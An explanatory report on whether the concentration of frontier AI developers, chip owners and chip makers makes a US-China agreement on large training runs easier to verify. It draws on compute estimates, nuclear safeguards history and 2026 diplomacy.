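# Does a small number of frontier AI developers make international agreements easier to verify?

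## What an AI agreement would ask inspectors to check

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to limits or duties on how the companies and agencies under their authority build and use the most capable AI systems. Governments have signed joint statements on the subject, but no treaty lets one state check another's AI development. Proposals for such a treaty usually start from the fact that only a handful of organisations are frontier developers, meaning companies or state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These organisations depend on chips and data centres that a few other firms make and own. The conclusion in many proposals is that cheating would therefore be easy to notice. How easy it would be depends on what inspectors have to check, which in turn depends on how developers make a model.

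### Training, inference and compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in areas such as coding or mathematics, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to write code inside the company that built it.

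All of this is multiplication and addition on an enormous scale. Compute is the word for the computing capacity that does the work, and also for the number of operations that a task consumes. For pretraining there is a serviceable rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Each token costs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. (Some models use only part of their weights on each token, and then only that part counts.)

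The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that is still the field's standard for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. In practice it reaches perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At that rate, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, 10,000 would need about 290 days, and 100,000 would need about a month. Fleets mix several generations and makes of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed.

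Memory limits also force developers to use many chips. The weights of the trillion-weight model fill about 2,000 gigabytes, and one H100 holds 80. Because the chips exchange results constantly during training, developers have mostly packed them into one building or campus, where a hundred thousand H100s draw well over 100 megawatts. People who think about arms control became interested in compute because a campus with its own electricity substation is hard to hide, unlike training code, which anyone can copy onto a memory stick.

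Compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a better training method gets more ability out of the same amount. The number of chips is also only a rough guide to the number of operations, since an H100 runs about twice as fast in a lower-precision number format. A cautious verifier who assumed that format and no idle time would conclude that 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

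### Verification and enforcement

Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and judging that evidence. An old nuclear case illustrates most parts of this process. In 1992 North Korea gave a declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it has that the agreement covers. In it, North Korea listed nuclear sites and reported that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, once. Inspectors visited, took samples, and concluded that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs then showed two places that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. Satellites used this way are an example of national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools for watching another state without its help. The agency asked to see both places, but North Korea refused.

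Verification worked in North Korea's case, but enforcement, which is what other states do about a breach once they know of it, failed. In 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the United Nations Security Council, which urged the country to comply but imposed no penalty. A later deal froze the plutonium programme for some years and then collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Having few developers might make a breach of an AI agreement easier to detect, but the agreement could still fail in the same way, even with excellent evidence.

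### Three promises and the evidence for them

States could promise each other quite different things about AI. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo gives examples of statements that a verifier might one day test. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it stands to benefit from demand for them, but its examples are useful because each fits a different promise.

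Suppose first that states agree that nobody will train a model with more than a set number of operations. The verifier then has to show that nobody in an entire country has broken the limit. To do that, it needs to know where all the large groups of chips are, how long they ran and what they ran. It can clear a small site by arithmetic alone, because a few hundred chips could not reach a limit such as 10^26 operations in any reasonable time. A large site that serves customers all day has enough capacity to break the limit, so the verifier also needs a workload check, which tests what declared chips were used for. Amodo gives the example of checking a statement that a given set of chips does only inference. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of its compute goes into generating the model's attempts, which is the same operation as inference. The check would also miss any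 undeclared site, meaning a covered data centre that a party has left out of its declaration.

A rule on release would require narrower checks. The states might agree that no model goes on sale until it has passed tests of, for instance, how much it would help someone to build a biological weapon. For each model, inspectors would check which tests were run, who ran them, what the scores were, and whether the model now in service is the one that was tested. Nobody has to count a country's chips for this, because outsiders can see a public release. They cannot see a developer using a model internally, so if the rule covers internal use too, verifiers would again need access to the data centre. Amodo's example of this is a model that a company runs for its own AI research.

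The third promise is advance notice of large runs. A notice is fairly easy to check once it arrives, because the run is permitted and the developer has already disclosed it. Amodo's matching example is checking that training follows the agreed code and data. Missing notices are harder to detect. A quarter without notices may mean that nobody started a large run, or that somebody started one without giving notice, and telling these apart takes the same knowledge of chips and sites as verifying a limit. The duty to give notice also has to depend on the running total of operations, not just the planned total, because a developer can plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, like the results, and continue past the threshold.

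### The reference case

In the reference case, two states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations in advance and to let each other monitor it, but the agreement forbids nothing. Inspectors would have to check whether each declared run is the one actually taking place, whether it is about as large as declared, and whether anyone has made a run above the threshold without declaring it.

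The threshold of 10^26 operations is illustrative. Nothing special happens inside a model at that point, and the largest training runs have since gone well past it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers in the United States to report on models trained above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Under these laws, a company must answer to an authority that can take it to court or fine it, whereas in the reference case it would face questions from a rival state that can do neither.

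### The argument from small numbers and its rival

In its simplest form, the argument for optimism is that few actors can reach the frontier, so inspectors need to watch only those few, which is feasible.

The argument's first step, that few organisations can train a frontier model, rests on cost. The arithmetic above gives it some support, but how few depends on the compute threshold the agreement sets. At 10^26 operations, a violator would need roughly 10,000 H100s for most of a year. At the European threshold, about 1,000 would be enough, and many more organisations can obtain that many. The next step, monitoring only those few, also assumes that inspectors know who they are and that nobody else gets enough chips by renting, borrowing or smuggling them. The last step, that inspection is therefore feasible, is based on the number of companies, but inspectors check buildings, chips and workloads.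 One company may own dozens of data centres and run thousands of different jobs in them.

A rival argument holds that having few developers makes each inspection harder to arrange, even though there are fewer places to visit. If five organisations hold most of a country's ability in AI, an inspector visiting any one of them could see secrets that matter to the whole nation. Those secrets are also physically small, since the trillion-weight model fits on a single portable drive. A government would therefore have more reason to refuse a visit than if the same knowledge were spread across fifty middling laboratories. The companies would also have more influence over the inspection rules, because their governments rely on them for growth and increasingly for defence, and because they employ many of the people competent to judge the evidence.

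The two arguments are compatible, which is the awkward part. Both could be right about different stages of the inspectors' work.

### Where diplomacy stands

Nothing the United States and China have agreed comes close to the reference case, though 2026 brought more movement than the years before it. Amodo reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support research on tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. It reports no offer by the companies to open their data centres to foreign inspectors. The research has been going on since 2020, when people from OpenAI, Google and several universities called for AI development that outsiders could verify. The pilots Amodo describes involve racks of chips, which are much smaller than a training campus.

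In September the two governments made AI a subject of their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of* that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. The two leaders did agree to a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in Washington's text and "in November 2026" in Beijing's. Washington's also calls the subject super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing's uses the ordinary term.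 ABC News judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability last.

The incident channel is a promise to give notice, so if no alert comes, the other side cannot tell whether there was no incident or someone decided not to report one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert.

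Some on the Chinese side seem to want more than a telephone line. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November session might take up. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the September talks had been too short for specifics. It listed a shared grading of AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a major risk, and a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. It also gave details on incident reporting: what a party must report, how quickly, with what information, and with what consequences if it fails to. Enforcing those consequences would require verification, because nobody can penalise an unreported incident without some independent way of learning that it happened.

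The American agenda only partly overlapped with this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could help prepare for a rule on release, but it doesn't create a duty that anyone could check.

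Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, which Xiong (2026) carries from the state news agency Xinhua in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Bessent described a firmer result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This agreement would be extremely hard to verify from outside, however many AI developers there are, because the evidence lies in command procedures that no army shows its rivals.

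Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the session as due that month. It remains unclear whether the session took place before the end of November and, if so, what resulted. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

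Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left open. In the same week, according to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. A state under that kind of pressure has good reason not to disclose how many chips it owns and where they are, but a verifier in the reference case would need to know both before doing anything else.

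## How many developers, chip owners and chip makers there are

An agreement on large training runs would involve a chain of organisations. Developers train the models, mostly on chips they don't own. Other firms design those chips, others manufacture them, and several governments have some authority over each link. "A handful" is about the right number of organisations for some links but far off for others, and the few organisations at one link are seldom the same as those at the next.

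Most of the public numbers come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who buys, owns and uses AI chips. Companies rarely publish this information, so the figures are estimates, some of them rough.

### Frontier developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI until SpaceX acquired it). Epoch AI believes these five had the most compute, but it started with American companies largely because it knows the American industry better. It has not yet covered Chinese developers, though it would also count the leading ones as frontier developers because they compete on capability with less hardware.

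A rough measure of the distance between the two groups is the gap between closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. On that score, the best open-weight models of early 2026 lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

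The lag looks longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the summer, the British government's AI institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Test scores may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

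An agreement that covered only companies within two months of the leader might therefore bind a few American firms and no Chinese ones, which would make it useless as an agreement between the United States and China. A cutoff of six or seven months would include the leading Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* refers to six leading AI firms in China, which would bring the total to eleven. Microsoft and Amazon also have teams building large models, but Epoch AI does not know how much compute those teams use.

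### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to enter service after sale, about 16 million of those H100-equivalents were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Even with the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half.

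Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing capacity each of the five developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the highest estimate, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but Google DeepMind's was close enough that it may have had more. The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running if installation takes three months. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half.

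On the first assumption, about 10 million H100-equivalents were being used by someone other than the five developers. Many are used to select the advertisements and videos shown on Google's and Meta's services. Others are used to serve smaller developers, run open-weight models or do work in biology and robotics. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 H100s about a month, so 10 million could in principle do a hundred such runs at once. In practice, most are already in commercial use, and no single organisation could bring them all together. But inspectors who monitored only the five developers would not see any of these chips.

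Even a frontier developer uses only a modest share of its compute for final training runs. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, most of it in chips Google designed itself. Not counting smuggled chips, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five.

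Only Google and Meta appear on both this list and the list of leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceXAI has its own data centres, but in spring 2026 it agreed to rent one of them, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to Anthropic. That site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector there would be examining Anthropic's work in a building that belongs to a competitor.

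A verifier who monitors developers deals with five or eleven companies that know exactly what they are training, but misses training runs by anyone else. Monitoring compute instead means dealing with chip owners, who know which customers rent how many chips and for how long, but may know little about what those customers run. The five hyperscalers seem few enough to monitor, but nearly a quarter of the world's AI compute belongs neither to them nor to the Chinese companies. SpaceXAI, smaller cloud firms and others own it, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down that share.

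It can also be unclear who should make the declaration. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not control them; including them would raise the total by around 25%. At a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, the buildings belong to a project of the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) only speculates that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, owns and uses the chips.

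### Designers, factories and governments

There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's chips alone provide over 60%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The four American designers rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for the logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC also joins the logic to stacks of fast memory, which is called advanced packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used nearly all of the world's supply of this memory in the second half of 2025. They also use 80–85% of the advanced packaging, but only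 about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, because phones and PCs need those too. Suppliers' records of memory and packaging would therefore be a better guide to AI chip output than their records of wafers.

TSMC is the narrowest point in the chip supply chain, which makes chips easier to count. But this complicates the reference case, because neither of the two states that signed the agreement governs TSMC in practice.

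States are hard to count because a company's headquarters and its activity can be in different countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count location and company headquarters separately. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity in Switzerland to only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. They point out that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government has control.

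ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese users have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026 and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies owned not much more than 1 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If a Chinese developer trains a model on an American company's chips in Malaysia, the Chinese, American and Malaysian governments all have some claim to know about it, but a treaty between the United States and China would not bind Malaysia.

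### China's separate chain

China is building a second supply chain, with Huawei as its main chip designer, SMIC as its leading logic chip manufacturer and CXMT as its largest memory maker. It is much smaller than the first. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

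The separation is also recent. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it from stockpiles. Epoch AI assumes that those stockpiles run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Beijing is aiming for more than that. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports a draft under which 80% of the grid's chips would be made in China. Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), so for now they are likely to stay in China.

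Chinese AI data centres are small by American standards. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Ulanqab campus is larger than Horinger, at 123,000 H100-equivalents.

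A site much smaller than Colossus 2 can still matter to an inspector. If Horinger used all its chips on one job, and they ran as efficiently as H100s usually do, it would reach 10^26 operations in a little over five weeks. Huawei's less mature software would probably make the job take longer, but the delay is unlikely to be long enough to put the site outside the agreement.

Chinese developers are also starting to build their own data centres. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its own data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the order would roughly match Horinger's current computing power. It would also take about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery may be slow. DeepSeek intends to use the chips only for inference,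 but a verifier would need a workload check to test that claim.

### How the estimates are made

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first divides chip makers' reported revenue by typical prices to get a number of chips. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among the companies, and Epoch AI checks their figures against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It then repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs and reports the range that contains 90% of the results. For chip sales, the top of the range is usually about twice the bottom.

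Estimating use takes more guesswork. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI can convert into a number of chips. Google publishes nothing comparable for DeepMind, so Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The resulting range, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, is wider than Anthropic's entire estimated use. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range of the five because nearly all of its chips were in two large data centres that analysts can study from outside. Outsiders can therefore measure a company that uses a few huge buildings for one purpose much more easily than a laboratory inside a conglomerate.

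Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity at Horinger. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside could draw. They identified which buildings were running from blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour. They assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with whatever chips it was selling about four months earlier. Their estimates range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of nearly four.

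The methods that rely on published accounts work least well in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres there, run by more than 60 operators. It notes that the biggest tenant files no annual report with American regulators, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own figure is over 24 gigawatts for data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

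Errors of this size have little effect on a ranking of companies, but they are far too large for finding a hidden training run. The 10,000 H100s that could reach the threshold within a year would be too few to detect within almost any of these ranges.

| What is counted | Count or share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 5 American, 6 Chinese | 2026 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| AI compute in operation | about 16 million H100-equivalents | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
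| Used by OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Dec 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Dec 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Used by Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Dec 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Dec 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Used by SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Dec 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Owned by five hyperscalers | 71%, up from 63% | end of 2025; early 2024 | Epoch AI |
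| Owned by Chinese companies | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Main chip designers | 5, with Nvidia over 60% of compute | 2026 | Epoch AI; Stanford HAI |
| Logic manufacturers | TSMC; SMIC in China | 2026 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Makers of fast memory | 3; CXMT expanding in China | 2026 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Location of compute added since 2022 | 72% United States, about 10% China | Oct 2026 | Epoch AI |
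| Huawei's yearly output | 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's | 2026, forecast | Epoch AI |
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months, up from 3 | May 2026; Oct 2025 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |

### Which numbers are rising and which are falling

The largest developers hold a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that anyone could pay for such growth for long unless AI transforms the economy. If it did happen, monitoring the largest developers would be nearly the same task as monitoring the world's compute.

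Ownership has also been concentrating, though that trend may be weakening. Nvidia reported that hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that its other customers led the growth. The Chinese companies' share of ownership had fallen by the end of 2025, but individual sites in China are still growing. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100-equivalents at Ulanqab in late 2027 and, in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), 141,000 at the Horinger campus in early 2028.

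The field of chip designers is widening. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic has become a customer for them. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* adds that OpenAI and Meta have made large commitments to AMD, and that OpenAI now runs some of its inference on chips from a smaller designer, Cerebras. However, Nvidia has absorbed the team and technology of another small designer, Groq. The number of Chinese developers near the frontier could fall, since Interconnects expects China's open-weight labs to be the first to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026.

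The number of organisations able to cross a fixed threshold is almost certainly rising. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At the end of 2025, 10,000 H100s were about 1/1,600 of the compute in operation, and at that growth rate they would be about 1/5,000 a year later. Negotiators could keep the list of covered companies short by raising the threshold every year, but this would exempt runs that counted as frontier training when the agreement began.

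## Accounting for chips from the factory to the data centre

Inspectors who want to rule out undeclared training runs could search for hidden buildings, or they could count chips. Compute accounting means matching the chips produced against the chips declared, located and retired. Anything left over is either a mistake in the records or hardware that someone may be using out of sight. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following the chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make them and partly because a developer could spread one training run over many small sites. (They use the phrase "compute accounting" for something narrower, a log of what each chip has been doing.)

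### How exact the count must be

Suppose that 20 million H100-equivalents exist, roughly the number sold by the end of 2025, and that inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 200,000 H100-equivalents. If each can do 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of that speed in practice, together they perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations a second

and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Other error rates give these results:

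| Share unaccounted for | H100-equivalents missing | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | nearly 5 months |
| 0.04% | 8,000 | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 4 years |

The calculation assumes that one party holds all the missing chips, has well over 200 megawatts to power them, and has connected them closely enough to work on a single job. A real gap would include spares in warehouses, dead chips that nobody reported and machines that two companies had both counted. A 1% gap is therefore weak evidence of a secret run, but inspectors could not rule one out, because a violator willing to take a year would need only one in 25 of the missing chips. With all the missing chips running at top speed in a lower-precision number format, the run would take three days instead of two weeks.

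To rule out a year-long training run, the accounts can be wrong by no more than about one chip in 2,500. This standard gets harder to meet as the world's stock of chips grows.

### Miller's plutonium calculation

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same accounting problem for decades. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' accounts of their nuclear material with on-site measurements. Reprocessing plants are the hardest places to check. They dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, which then moves through tanks and pipes in solution. Operators and inspectors can't count it item by item, so they estimate the amount from the solution's volume and plutonium concentration.

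In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much plutonium could disappear from a plant like the one then planned at Rokkasho in Japan, with a capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) sets out his calculation. The International Atomic Energy Agency wanted to be able to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. Miller's figures imply that about 7,500 kilograms would pass through the plant each year, so 8 kilograms was about 0.1% of the flow, while the measurement error was about 1%.

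The agency had a formula for the smallest loss that the accounts could be expected to reveal:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard errors. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard errors. A real loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time. With a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, Miller calculated that the smallest loss meeting both conditions was 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs.

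The chip example assumed a shortfall of 1%. If 1% is instead the standard error of the whole count, as it was for Miller, the formula implies that a party would have to hide about 660,000 H100-equivalents before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. That many could finish the run in four and a half days.

Plutonium accounting also ran into trouble in later years. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan was short by about 69 kilograms, much of it powder stuck to the inside of sealed equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator resisted. After the dispute became public, resolving the discrepancy took more than two years and $100 million. In 2003 Japan admitted that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have received since 1977, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months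 later it reduced the unexplained part to 59 kilograms. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months, even though the operator had described its near-continuous accounting system as fully operational.

Lyman attributes these gaps mostly to innocent causes, namely residue, scrap, bad estimates and a leak. But establishing those causes took months or years, and until then the accounts alone could not rule out theft.

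Each of these discrepancies arose at a single site with a single operator, so even complete concentration did not improve the measurements. Concentration reduces the number of ledgers that inspectors have to read, but not the percentage error in each one. It can even make the total error larger. If 100 owners each held an equal share of the chips and made independent, honest errors of 1%, those errors would largely cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.1%. If one owner held all the chips and made a 1% error, the total error would be 1%.

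Chips are much easier to count than plutonium, though, because they are solid objects that makers can number, while some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. For new chips, the error could in principle be far below 1%. The remaining errors would come from people losing track of chips or lying about them, and the opportunities for both vary from one stage of a chip's life to the next.

### Factory output and first sale

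Having a small number of companies helps verification most at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose tracking every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. They consider this feasible because only a handful of companies package the chips or make their memory. If tracking failed, states could stop production, since there are so few plants to close. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty.

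Having a few companies at this stage is more useful than having just one, because inspectors can compare their records. Each H100 carries five working stacks of memory, so inspectors can use the memory makers' delivery records to work out the maximum number of chips TSMC could have finished. If TSMC reported far fewer, the companies would have to account for the missing memory. To hide chips, companies in two countries would have to falsify their records consistently. Inspectors would also need to see what happens to chips that fail the factory's tests, because a working chip labelled as scrap would never be counted.

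Factory records show who placed an order, but that may not be the real customer. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that the US government's rules of 16 November reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. The Biden administration had introduced those restrictions, but nobody was fully enforcing them.

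Designers such as Nvidia hold the next set of records, which cover sales. Many of their chips go to companies that build servers and sell them on, so the designer's records may end one or two sales before the chips reach a data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes that makers report their output and sales to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. This comparison should work well for the five hyperscalers, which buy in bulk, keep proper accounts and own most of the chips, but it would be slow for other buyers.

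### A register, and the chips already sold

A register would connect these records by giving each chip an entry under its own serial number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a register that follows chips from fabrication to destruction as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the register lists each chip's owner and location and is updated with every sale. No international register of this kind exists.

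There would be a single register, but every owner would supply entries for it. The five hyperscalers could supply most of them, and the rest would have to come from Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers, universities and anyone else with a few racks. An allowed error of one in 2,500 leaves very little room for mistakes by any of them.

Chips sold before the register opened are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how well outsiders can trace chips. Of 20.2 million chips (the figure matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million to a particular company and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner between hundreds of thousands and millions, which is at least the 1% in the worked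 example and may be more than 5%. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large ones.

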